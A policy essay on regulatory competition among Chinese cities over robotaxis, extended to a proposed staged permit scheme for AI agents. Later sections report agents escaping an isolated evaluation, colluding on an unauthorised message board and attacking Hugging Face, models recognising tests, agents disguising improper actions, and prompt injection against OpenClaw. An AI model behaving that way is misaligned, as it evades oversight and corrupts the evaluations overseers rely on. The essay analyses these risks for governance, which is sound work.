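Suppose two mayors want the same robotaxi company, which is worth 10 points to the mayor who gets it. If both cities have strict rules, or both have loose rules, each has an even chance of getting the company. If only one has loose rules, the company goes there. Under loose rules the company causes 12 points of harm, but the host city's mayor bears only 3 of them, because the rest falls on later officials and on places outside the two cities. The table shows a mayor's average result.

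| | Rival city is strict | Rival city is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Own city is strict** | 5 | 0 |
| **Own city is loose** | 7 | 3.5 |

Each mayor does better by loosening safety rules, whatever the other does, so both loosen them and each ends up with 3.5 points instead of 5. If the host mayor suffered all 12 points of harm, a mayor who won the company with loose rules would lose 2 points, so neither would try it. A 4-point penalty from the central government for loosening the rules would also keep both mayors from doing so.

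The numbers are invented, but the incentives they describe are not far-fetched. What matters is how well each condition describes Chinese cities.

### What officials gain from growth

The usual argument is that Chinese leaders compete for promotion and the Communist Party promotes those whose areas grow fastest. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, followed the top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

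Researchers disagree about whether economic growth is also linked to promotion for city leaders. Luo and Qin (2021), in *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century*, found a link from 2000 to 2018, with stronger evidence for party secretaries, who outrank mayors. But Michael Wiebe, in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), collected data on city leaders and found no link.

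The basis for promoting officials has also changed. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, analysed 3.7 million policy documents from 2004 to 2020. Before 2013, officials who were one standard deviation more innovative had about 8 per cent better promotion prospects. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials gained a similar advantage from carrying out central orders quickly and thoroughly.

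This weakens the argument that cities are racing each other, but less than it first appears to, because the central government wants large-scale use of automated driving by 2030. A mayor who issues permits quickly can also be doing what the central government wants.

Luo and colleagues also found that cities were less likely to copy each other when their leaders were close rivals, with similar ages, education and careers. This reluctance should slow a race to the bottom, in which each city has to respond to the others, but it should also slow the spread of good safety rules. Shenzhen is an exception, since its Transport Bureau openly said it was borrowing from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

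### Whether companies can choose between cities

Large robotaxi companies have many cities to choose from. Pony.ai runs fully driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen and has begun to deploy cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, a district of Zhuhai. It received road-test permits in Changsha on 30 November 2026, according to *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (Monika, 2026).

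A taxi company cannot serve passengers in Shanghai from a small city with lenient rules, so Shanghai can impose fairly strict requirements before companies give up on it. Factories, research offices and early test fleets can move more easily, so smaller cities have a better chance of attracting them.

Moving is also expensive for small firms. In *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu describe the early years of their self-driving start-up, PerceptIn. The company had to start the permit process from zero in each new Chinese city. Across China, Europe, Japan and the United States, it spent 42 per cent of its annual budget on regulatory matters, compared with an average of 13 per cent for software companies.

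Wu and Liu also recall that test permits hardly existed in China in 2017, and that start-ups tested on motorways and in thinly populated rural areas instead. A city that writes no rules can therefore be more dangerous than one with loose rules, because companies may test there without telling anyone.

### Where the harm falls

Most of the harm from a bad robotaxi is local and easy to see. Wuhan's residents sat in the traffic jams of March 2026, which the city's police had to clear. A mayor has more reason to worry about such harm than about smoke that drifts into the next province.

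Deaths are different because they are rare. A fleet of 400 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day covers about 29 million kilometres a year. Kalra and Paddock put the American rate at one death per 148 million kilometres. If the cars were twice as deadly as that, they would kill about 1.2 people in three years on average. A mayor who let in this fleet and moved to another post after three years would then have about a 30 per cent chance, or e^(−1.2), of leaving before anyone had died.

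A failure in one city can also harm others. After the outage in Wuhan, the national freeze on new permits stopped companies from expanding in places where nothing had gone wrong.

### How competition can raise standards

In *Trading Up* (1995), the American political scientist David Vogel described the opposite movement, toward stricter standards. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to ignore. Once they had built cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's. German carmakers whose exports already met American limits came to support stricter limits in Europe.

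Vogel's argument applies best to things that are costly to vary from place to place. Shanghai's draft measures require a backup control link in driverless cars. A company that wants to work there will probably fit one to every car it builds, since running two production lines costs more. It has no such reason to use Shanghai's staffing levels elsewhere. In Jiangmen it can start with one remote officer for every three cars, while in Shanghai it needs permission for that. If competition weakens any rules, they will more likely be those on staffing, fleet size and reporting than those on the vehicle itself.

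Chinese coal mines provide a closer example of competition over safety. In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi studied quarterly deaths from mining accidents in 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011 (Peking University's National School of Development, 2017). Deaths in one city tended to rise and fall with deaths in other cities in the same province. The link did not weaken with distance within the province, but it disappeared at the provincial border. Competition between officials could explain this pattern, because city leaders compete mainly with others in their own province, whereas geology and coal prices do not stop at provincial borders.

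The link was stronger between cities of similar size and political standing, and it grew when the central government tightened mine safety and began to judge officials on it. Shi and Xi conclude that competition for promotion amplified the central government's safety campaign. The same competition could also weaken safety, since an official who only has to match neighbouring cities can relax standards when those cities do.

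Jia and Nie (2017) studied the same industry in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* and argued that giving local governments more control makes collusion between regulators and mines more likely. The two studies are compatible because local control is dangerous when the central government judges local governments only on output, but much less so when it also judges them on deaths.

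The ministries already receive reports on self-driving cars every June and December. The ministries could rank cities by serious crashes per million kilometres, which would give mayors a career reason to care about safety. They would have to check the figures against hospital and insurance records, because a ranking would also give mayors a reason to hide crashes.

### What happens when cities want a pilot to succeed

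Pilots can also mislead the central government even when no city lowers its standards. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied this in *Policy Experimentation in China*, using 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020.

In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the chosen places had a higher average income per person than the others in the year before the experiment began. The gap was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 50.5 per cent of the experiments. The bias towards richer places was worse for policies the government was unsure about, where it most needed a fair sample.

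Political factors explain nearly half of the bias. City leaders with better promotion prospects joined more experiments. Ministries assigned 28.8 per cent more experiments to provinces where their minister had once worked. Places with recent unrest were less likely to take part.

Local governments also tried harder during the trial, spending about 5 per cent more in the field that the policy covered. Other places did not do this when the policy became national. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion, but taking part in a failed one was not associated with any increase.

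Wang and Yang then tested whether the central government allowed for all this. They looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales because of their terrain and national interest rates, which had nothing to do with the policy on trial. If a county's land income doubled in this way, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. Officials apparently credited the policy with the effects of the extra income.

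Overall, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller outside the pilot areas. In a reform of county finances in more than 1,100 counties, richer counties gained and poorer ones lost. Wang and Yang estimate that the net effect nationwide would have been zero.

The self-driving pilots fit this pattern well. The carbon-trading experiment of 2011, one of Wang and Yang's examples, took place in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing, Guangdong and Hubei, whose capital is Wuhan. The four main robotaxi cities were all in that group or in a province that was. Beijing has also paid for roadside sensors across 600 square kilometres. A staffing rule that works there may fail in a poorer city with no sensors and few engineers in its transport bureau.

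The comparison is limited because Wang and Yang measured growth, not accidents, and did not ask whether China would have done better without experiments. It also makes sense to test a dangerous machine first where hospitals, police and regulators are strongest. But national officials should then expect results to get worse as the technology spreads, and should ask for a second round of pilots in ordinary cities before relaxing any standards.

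The promotion figures suggest another risk, which is that mayors may keep bad news quiet if a successful pilot helps their careers and a failed one does not. Wuhan promised to publish its findings on the Apollo Go outage and apparently had not done so eight months later. This incentive could explain why, though there may be other causes.

### Subsidies, targets and quick permits

Cities compete by offering subsidies. In November 2024 the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area offered 6 yuan per kilometre for driverless vehicles in public services such as cleaning, transport and deliveries, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing to Speed up Expansion of Autonomous Driving Demonstration Zone* (2024). Each company can receive at most 3 million yuan a year.

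A vehicle that drives 200 kilometres a day would earn 1,200 yuan from this subsidy, more than three times the 338 yuan that Pony.ai's newest robotaxis in Shenzhen earned per day. However, the subsidy is capped at 500,000 kilometres a year, enough for about seven such vehicles, so it is generous for a small trial but makes little difference to a fleet of hundreds. It pays by distance, so companies earn as much for an easy kilometre as for a difficult one.

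Pingshan district's industry measures offer up to 1.5 million yuan to certain vehicle-technology firms that set up or relocate there and invest at least 30 million yuan. The subsidy therefore covers at most 5 per cent of a firm's investment. If a firm moves from a neighbouring district to collect the money, China as a whole gains nothing.

None of these payments relaxes a safety rule. They may even reduce the pressure to relax the rules, because a city that can attract companies with money has less need to attract them with leniency. The danger is that officials will later hesitate to suspend a company that they paid to come.

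Targets may matter more. Shanghai's *Model-Speed Smart Travel* plan sets targets of more than six million passengers, more than 800,000 standard containers of freight and 2,000 square kilometres of open area by 2027. It also includes training for safety officers and better emergency response, but no numerical target for crashes or takeovers. Officials tend to work towards the numbers in their plans. The passenger target includes buses, though, so the city could come close to it without rushing its taxi rollout.

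The speed of permits in newer cities is weaker evidence that competition lowers safety standards than it seems. Pony.ai said in April 2026 that its preparations in Changsha were going to plan, and its permits came seven months later, though the national freeze probably explains part of the wait. The permits also cover only road tests, so Pony.ai had to start at the first stage even though it already had driverless services in four of China's largest cities.

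Shenzhen provides the best evidence that cities are competing to loosen their rules. Its transport bureau cited competition between places over driverless operation as a reason to change the rules, and the city then dropped its requirement for a driver in Level 4 cars in 2026. But that requirement was older than most driverless services, and the bureau's new rules required companies to qualify before using harder roads. Shenzhen seems mostly to have replaced a ban on driverless cars with conditions for operating them.

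### Rules that became stricter

Other changes in 2026 were evidence against a race to loosen safety standards. Shanghai's final measures cut the deadline for sending staff to a stranded driverless car from two hours to 15 minutes, probably because of Wuhan's outage, while rival cities were trying to attract the same companies. But Shanghai has enough passengers to make demands of those companies, so its example is weak evidence of what a smaller city would risk.

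On 28 October 2026, Jining, in Shandong province, deleted a clause that, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, had allowed for exploratory tests of driverless delivery, cleaning and vending machines outside the usual system of number plates. Deleting it does not ban such tests. Yantai, in the same province, had introduced a full set of rules for similar machines almost six months earlier, so Jining may simply have been tidying up its rules. Its decision at least shows that a small city can remove a concession without waiting for other cities to do so.

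The national freeze is the strongest evidence against a race to lower safety standards, because the central government imposed it within weeks on every city at once. But the government acted only after a failure that the whole country could see, and it left existing fleets alone. It might not notice a slow decline in staffing or reporting, which would produce no single, visible failure.

The evidence suggests that cities compete mainly by offering money, access to roads and fast service. They have both loosened and tightened their safety rules, apparently more in response to better technology and developments in Wuhan than to each other.

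### Why different thresholds do not prove a race

Entry requirements vary widely, even within one city. The table compares the rules for paid pilots in two Shenzhen districts. Pingshan's rules are in force, while Longhua's are a draft.

| | Pingshan | Longhua (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience before an ordinary paid pilot** | 30,000 km anywhere in China, or 10,000 km in Pingshan | 24 months and 1,000,000 km, including 100,000 km in Shenzhen |
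| **Deadline to report an ordinary crash** | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| **Deadline to report a serious crash** | 1 hour | 12 hours |

Longhua would set far stricter conditions than Pingshan for starting, but would give companies much longer to report crashes. It would also let officials suspend a company for 12 months for failing to report as required. Which district looks lax therefore depends on whether one compares the distance requirements or the reporting deadlines.

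Jiangmen is hard to classify for similar reasons. It requires tests and demonstrations before a paid pilot, as the Shenzhen districts do, and it makes companies publish their fares. Its remote staffing is thinner than Shanghai's, but its minimum training hours may partly compensate.

Comparing required test distances can be misleading even when the rules look the same. One district may count each car's kilometres separately while another adds them up across cars. If dangerous situations come up five times as often in a crowded centre as in a quiet suburb, 10,000 kilometres in the centre reveal as much as 50,000 in the suburb, so a lower threshold in the centre would be reasonable.

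A race also requires change over time, since two cities may have had very different rules for years without either paying attention to the other. To show a race, one would have to find a city that lowered a requirement soon after a rival did, without new safety evidence, and that wanted the same companies. Shenzhen comes closest, but the new conditions there make even that case unclear.

### Recognising another city's tests

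Repeating the same laboratory test in every city wastes money and favours large companies, as PerceptIn's experience shows. Shanghai's plan therefore promotes mutual recognition of test results across the Yangtze delta. Shenzhen's draft rules support mutual recognition between the city's districts. Guangdong province would promote recognition of licences as well as results, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The province set out this aim in a plan to improve the business environment, in which it also tells officials to allow whatever the rules do not prohibit.

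Recognition of other cities' test results can also make the system much weaker even if no city lowers its standard. Suppose each of ten cities has a 10 per cent chance of passing a car with a serious fault. If a company can try all ten, and every city accepts a pass from any other, its chance of getting that car approved rises from 10 per cent with a single city to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If one city is more careless than the rest, companies will go there first.

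The simplest remedy is a national register of every test, including failures. A city that saw nine failures and one pass would know to give the pass little weight. Cities could also share the test data as well as the pass-or-fail results, as Shanghai's plan proposes for the Yangtze River Delta.

Pingshan already has a useful safeguard in its distance rule, under which one kilometre driven in the district counts as much as three driven elsewhere. The ratio is crude, but it means experienced companies don't have to start again, while newcomers still have a reason to learn the district's roads.

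Recognising another city's licences is riskier than recognising its test results. A test result describes the car, which is the same in both cities, but a licence also reflects a judgement about particular roads, staff and emergency plans, which may differ.

### Competition for AI companies

Cities compete for AI companies in much the same way. The Beijing development area hands out computing vouchers worth 100 million yuan a year in total, with a limit of 20 million per company. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, interviewed experts and concluded that competition between regional clusters for talent and capital was helping Chinese AI to advance.

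Competition between cities became unusually visible in March 2026. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported that hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on 6 March to have OpenClaw installed. OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that can manage email, book flights and run programs on a user's computer.

The next day, Shenzhen's Longgang district published ten draft measures to support OpenClaw developers and "one-person companies". Wuxi's high-tech district followed with twelve on 9 March (CnTechPost, *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers*, 2026). Hefei's high-tech zone offered computing vouchers of up to 10 million yuan (Yicai Global, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). Within a week, six districts had published drafts that looked nearly identical, with support of up to 20 million yuan per recipient (Cheng,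 *China's OpenClaw push*, 2026).

Central agencies were warning about OpenClaw at the same time. On 8 March MIIT said that some copies had high-risk settings that could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks. On 10 March the national computer emergency team warned that attackers could take full control of the software, because it has wide access to the user's system and weak default settings. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reported that the team cited cases of malicious plug-ins and of prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions.

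The conflict between Shenzhen and the central government was smaller than The Standard's headline, *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*, suggests. The districts had published drafts, the warnings concerned unsafe settings, and nobody had banned the software or relaxed a rule. Longgang published its draft a day before MIIT's alert.

Still, the subsidies could do harm even if officials don't loosen any rules. They encouraged people to install an agent quickly, and Tencent's session drew children and retirees as well as developers, according to teiss' *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*. If an attacker takes over an agent in Longgang, the victims may be customers anywhere in China. The district attracts the companies but bears only part of the damage, which is the fourth condition for a race.

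The districts had an easy way to reduce the risk. Shenzhen Government Online reported that Longgang planned service zones that would install OpenClaw for free. If the district paid only for installations with safe settings and limited access, the subsidy would help put the central agencies' advice into practice as more people adopted the software.

### Whether an AI company could escape a rule by moving

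An AI company can move more easily than a taxi company, because it can serve the whole country from any city. If cities set the safety rules for models, they would therefore be very likely to compete for companies by loosening them. At present cities do not set these rules. A chatbot needs the same CAC filing in Hefei as in Beijing, and a national standard sets the pass marks.

Local offices differ in how they apply the rules. Provincial CAC offices review each file first, and Beijing's officials advertise quick reviews, so a company could choose its home province partly to get a fast or friendly review. The national office still makes the final decision but probably cannot repeat every check. If one province became careless, the first sign might be a rise in the share of files that the national office sends back.

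Shanghai's list of minor violations that officials will not punish gives companies another small reason to prefer that city, though it does not change their duties.

Few rules cover the most serious risks from AI, so companies have little to escape by moving to another city. The filing rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and no city has filled that gap. Competition may be part of the reason, because the first city to require tests for dangerous abilities would bear the economic loss alone, and its companies could leave without losing customers. Competition between cities is therefore more likely to prevent new AI safety rules than to weaken existing ones.

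### Evidence that would settle the question

The best test would compare crash rates before and after a city changed its rules with rates over the same period in cities that kept theirs. The other cities are needed because the technology keeps improving, so crashes could fall in a city that loosened its rules but fall faster elsewhere. Ideally, the researchers would follow one company's cars, running the same software, in all the cities.

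Crash counts alone would take too long to show whether a looser rule had made robotaxis less safe. If robotaxis had reported crashes at the same rate as American drivers, about 1.2 per million kilometres, and a looser rule raised that rate by half, researchers would need about 78 crashes from before the change to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Recording that many would take about 66 million kilometres of driving, and researchers would need the same distance again after the change. Beijing's test vehicles had driven only about that distance in total by July 2026, and a fleet of 400 cars would need more than two years to cover it in each period.

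Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting takeovers, near misses and minimal-risk manoeuvres. If these events were a hundred times as frequent as crashes, the same fleet could produce enough of them in about eight days before the change and eight days after it. Shanghai's platform already collects such events, but researchers would have to check that companies had not changed how they record them.

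Crash data would show whether a looser rule did harm, but not why the city adopted it. To learn why, researchers would need a dated list of every change to staffing ratios, thresholds, fleet caps and reporting deadlines. They could then use Shi and Xi's approach to test whether cities respond more to rivals in their own province than to equally close cities in other provinces. If cities loosened their rules soon after rivals in their own province did, and takeovers per kilometre then rose for the same software, that would be strong evidence that competition weakens safety standards. If rules changed mainly after central orders or major failures, the central government's attention to safety would matter far more than competition between mayors.

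## Applying the permit procedure to frontier AI

An AI company could take a model or agent through much the same permit steps that a robotaxi company follows for its cars, and China already has some parts of such a procedure.

The closest official text is a set of joint opinions on AI agents that the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) issued in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them into English. The opinions mostly list rules and tools for officials to develop, so they are far less specific than a city permit. In the table, the second column contains suggestions and the third describes what exists.

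| Vehicle step | Possible AI counterpart | What China has now | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-course test | Tests of dangerous abilities on an isolated network | A CAC test, mainly of content | An agent may get out of the test network |
| Approved roads and hours | Limits on users, tools and computing power | General policy on what agents may decide | An agent's actions reach other places |
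| Qualifying distance | Evaluations and a set number of supervised tasks | No set amount of supervised use | Attackers search for the worst faults |
| Remote safety officer | Staff and software that monitor agents | Policy support and companies' own systems | An agent can act faster than a person can check |
| Approval of software changes | Review of new versions and new tools | Companies reassess important updates themselves | A small change can add a dangerous ability |
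| Suspension | Withdrawal of accounts and access | CAC powers over public services | Nobody can withdraw a published model |

### Tools and accounts in place of roads

A road-test permit lists the roads a car may use. A permit for an agent could list the tools and accounts it may use, so that a booking agent could search for flights and hold a seat but not access the customer's bank account. The May opinions make a related distinction between decisions only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent has done on its own and to overrule it.

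Limits on spending and computing power would work somewhat like a speed limit. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that such limits, along with access permissions and a way to shut the system down, keep humans in control, and that American warnings about runaway agents sometimes exaggerate the danger. They may be right about a well-built system, but software enforces most of these limits, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws may find one in the software that enforces them.

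A city's border is harder to reproduce for an AI agent. Shenzhen could restrict an agent to customers in Shenzhen, but the agent's emails and payments would still reach Beijing or Berlin.

### Evaluations in place of kilometres

Supervised tasks would expose an AI agent to ordinary work, much as road tests expose a car to ordinary traffic. If the agent misreads decimal points, the errors will show up within a few thousand invoices. But these tasks would reveal little about whether it can break into a bank's computer systems, because ordinary customers do not ask for that. Officials would have to test for that ability separately.

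Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in a July 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, *China's Mythos Moment*, that companies give the CAC accounts to use for testing, but that the required tests do not cover hacking. He also said that Chinese developers test for extreme risks much less, and with less sophistication, than American developers do. Outside testers fill part of the gap. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), reported in August that the consultancy's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, but no Chinese permit appears to depend on those results.

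### People who watch the agents

A remote safety officer usually has some time to act, because a robotaxi that needs help has often already stopped. But an AI agent can send a hundred emails while a reviewer reads the first. A permit would therefore have to require the agent to wait for a reviewer before taking irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data, and leave most other actions to automatic monitoring.

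Even light human review takes many people. Suppose 50,000 users each give an agent 20 tasks a day, and software flags one task in 200 for a person to check. That makes 5,000 checks a day. At three minutes each, they take 250 hours, or the full working day of about 32 people.

Some Chinese companies already monitor their models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said its GLM-5.3 had systems to screen risky requests and watch the model's work, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Shanghai receives much of the data that robotaxi companies see.

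### New versions and new tools

AI companies do not file every version of a model. Sheehan noted that the CAC's register lists far fewer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba than those companies offer on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

Yet new versions can make earlier test results obsolete, as they do for cars. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it behaves. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, changes these weights.

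An agent can also become more dangerous while its model stays the same. The trade publication Compliance Week warns that adding a tool or retraining the model can take a product past a threshold that its original filing did not cover. If an agent has only drafted emails, for example, officials should review it again before it can send them, just as a car needs permission before it drives on a harder class of road.

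### Withdrawing access and paying for harm

If a company runs a model only on its own servers, officials can stop the model more easily than a fleet of cars. When Anthropic suspended its models in 2026 in response to a single US government directive, customers' systems stopped working overnight, according to Compliance Week. A permit to use a model in hospitals or banks would therefore need to require a backup as well as a way to shut the model down.

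China may also have broader powers to act early. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* points out that China's Emergency Response Law covers prevention and detection as well as response. It is less clear when officials would treat a dangerous model as an emergency.

Chinese courts already treat AI software differently from AI in physical machines. Under the Supreme People's Court's September opinion, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the standard is harsher for AI in a physical machine. If a city applied its robotaxi insurance rules to AI agents, it would have to decide who pays when an agent empties a customer's account and nobody was at fault.

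### One model in every city at once

When one fault stopped many of Apollo Go's robotaxis in Wuhan, the cars could block streets only in that city, but an AI model runs wherever someone has an account or a copy, and one flaw can affect all its users at once. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that developers have put more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that much of this use is hard to track.

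With a hosted service, which runs on the company's own servers, the company can at least choose its users. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. China could enforce such a limit fairly well, because people there already pass several identity checks to get online. A cap of 5,000 users in one city is therefore practical, but it does not limit how many people the agent's actions can affect.

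### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall a model with published weights the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty car. Anyone can keep a copy, change it and pass it on, and neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files have gone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once the weights are published, but thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

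China faces this problem more than most countries because several of its leading companies publish their best models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. An American and British government analysis found that leading Chinese models were well behind the best American ones in hacking ability, but that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not regard Kimi K3's release as an unacceptable risk.

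A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this score beat those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons before.

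The two weeks resemble a demonstration stage with a handful of users. But a robotaxi company next moves to a slightly larger fleet that officials can still stop, whereas Z.ai moved straight to unlimited and permanent use. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit what the model itself could do. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people can bypass built-in safeguards by training a published model further. Teaching a model a missing skill probably takes more work than training it to stop refusing requests, so Moonshot's method may delay misuse.

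China has also begun to require registration before open releases. In October, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for overseas use (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Registration is part of export policy, but officials could add a safety test to it.

Open weights have benefits for safety too. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, ran its own evaluations of that model. Only the Shanghai authorities and the companies can examine a robotaxi there so closely.

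### Danger before any public service

OpenAI's own unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) cites the break-in as evidence against the view that open models are riskier. The American evaluator METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

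A car on a closed course might damage a barrier or injure an engineer, but these agents left their equivalent of a closed course and harmed a company that had no part in the test. A vehicle-style permit procedure would have started too late, because its first step is a test on a site presumed to be safe.

Developers can also train a model to have dangerous abilities on purpose. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws. The model therefore had this skill, and was worth stealing, before any customer could use it. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese officials have discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology.

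An AI permit procedure would have to begin while the model is still inside the company. It could require an outside check of the isolated network before dangerous tests, a report when a training run passes a set size, and another review before the model gets access to the company's computers. The CAC's generative AI rules do not cover purely internal use, so these requirements would need a new legal basis.

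### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the tests. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as the more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

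An agent can recognise a test without cheating on it, but some agents do try to exploit tests. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Chinese researchers have found agents that put finishing the task ahead of safety and disguise improper actions as legitimate ones. The House committee warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

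A permit procedure can account for agents that behave differently in tests by comparing their test results with their real work. If an agent asks for permission before 99 per cent of payments in the test but only 90 per cent in service, officials should distrust its other test results too. The comparison needs live data, so monitoring matters even more for agents than for cars. The comparison cannot cover an ability that the model has never used outside a test.

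### Why a clean record proves even less

Under the 3/*n* bound on the rate of rare events, up to three events are still plausible in the next run of the same length after any run without an event. That could mean three crashes for a robotaxi fleet, or three epidemics for a model that could help someone spread a dangerous virus.

The bound also assumes that the next run will resemble the last one, which is a poor assumption when the danger comes from a few malicious users. Suppose one person in a million has the intention and skill to cause a disaster with a model's help. A trial with 50,000 users then has about a 95 per cent chance of including no such person, in which case it could run perfectly for years without testing the danger. If the company later opens the service to 100 million people, about 100 of them will have that intention and skill.

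Attackers also learn from each other, so a method one discovers can spread within hours, whereas a sharp bend in a road does not get harder when other cars take it.

For harm on this scale, regulators need evidence of the most harmful things a model can do. If experts with full access and no safeguards cannot get useful help with a weapon, that is much stronger evidence of safety than a billion harmless conversations. If they can, regulators have to judge whether the safeguards will hold, and a record of harmless use helps only a little with that.

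### A permit for one agent service

A staged permit could still work for more ordinary risks. Suppose a company in Shenzhen offers small firms an agent that reads and pays invoices and submits forms to the city government. The company keeps the model on its own servers. No Chinese city appears to issue such a permit, and the figures below are invented to show how its parts would fit together.

The city could not license the model itself, and the company would still need its CAC filing. But the agent needs credentials to log in to the city's computer systems, and the city can attach conditions to those credentials, much as the police do with a test car's temporary number plate. Financial regulators would also have to agree to payments.

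| Stage | Maximum users | What the agent may do | Clean days before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | None | Handle fake accounts and money | None; it must pass the test |
| Supervised trial | 500 | Prepare actions that a person approves | 30 |
| Limited service | 5,000 | Pay up to 1,000 yuan a day per user by itself | 90 |
| Paid service | 50,000 | The same, for a fee | None; the permit ends after 18 months |

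For the entry test, an outside laboratory would send the agent 3,000 invoices with hidden instructions to pay the wrong person. If the agent made no wrong payments, its failure rate against attacks of that type would be unlikely to exceed one in 1,000. A second team would spend two weeks trying to get the agent out of its test network. A new model version or tool would have to pass the relevant tests and complete a one-week trial with 500 users before general release.

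The city would receive a live record of each tool the agent used, each action it refused and each time a person corrected it. The city would see the contents of invoices only after an incident. Every quarter it would publish the number of tasks, unauthorised actions and complaints.

The company would have one hour to report a data leak, an intrusion into another system or an attempt to evade monitoring. It would have to give the city the basic facts within 24 hours and an analysis within five days, and publish an account of the cause within 30 days. If it did not know the cause by then, it would have to publish what it had ruled out.

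Under the stop rule, the company would automatically cancel the agent's credentials within five minutes if the agent used a tool not on its list, altered its own records or made the same kind of wrong payment for three users in a day. The city could also cancel the credentials it had issued, without waiting for the company. Before the agent could return, the company would have to explain the fault and the agent would have to pass a new test designed around it. The agent would then restart one stage lower.

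A clean period at one stage would not rule out daily serious errors at the next. If each user gives the agent 20 tasks a day, 500 users produce 300,000 tasks in 30 days. Even if none of those tasks leads to a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 100,000. The next 5,000 users would produce 100,000 tasks a day, so there could still be one serious error a day on average.

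If a company goes *d* days without an error and then expands use *k*-fold, up to 3*k*/*d* errors a day remain plausible. To bring that down to one a month, the company would need 900 error-free days before a tenfold expansion, or 180 before each doubling. Few companies would wait that long, so the permit also has to limit the damage from each error.

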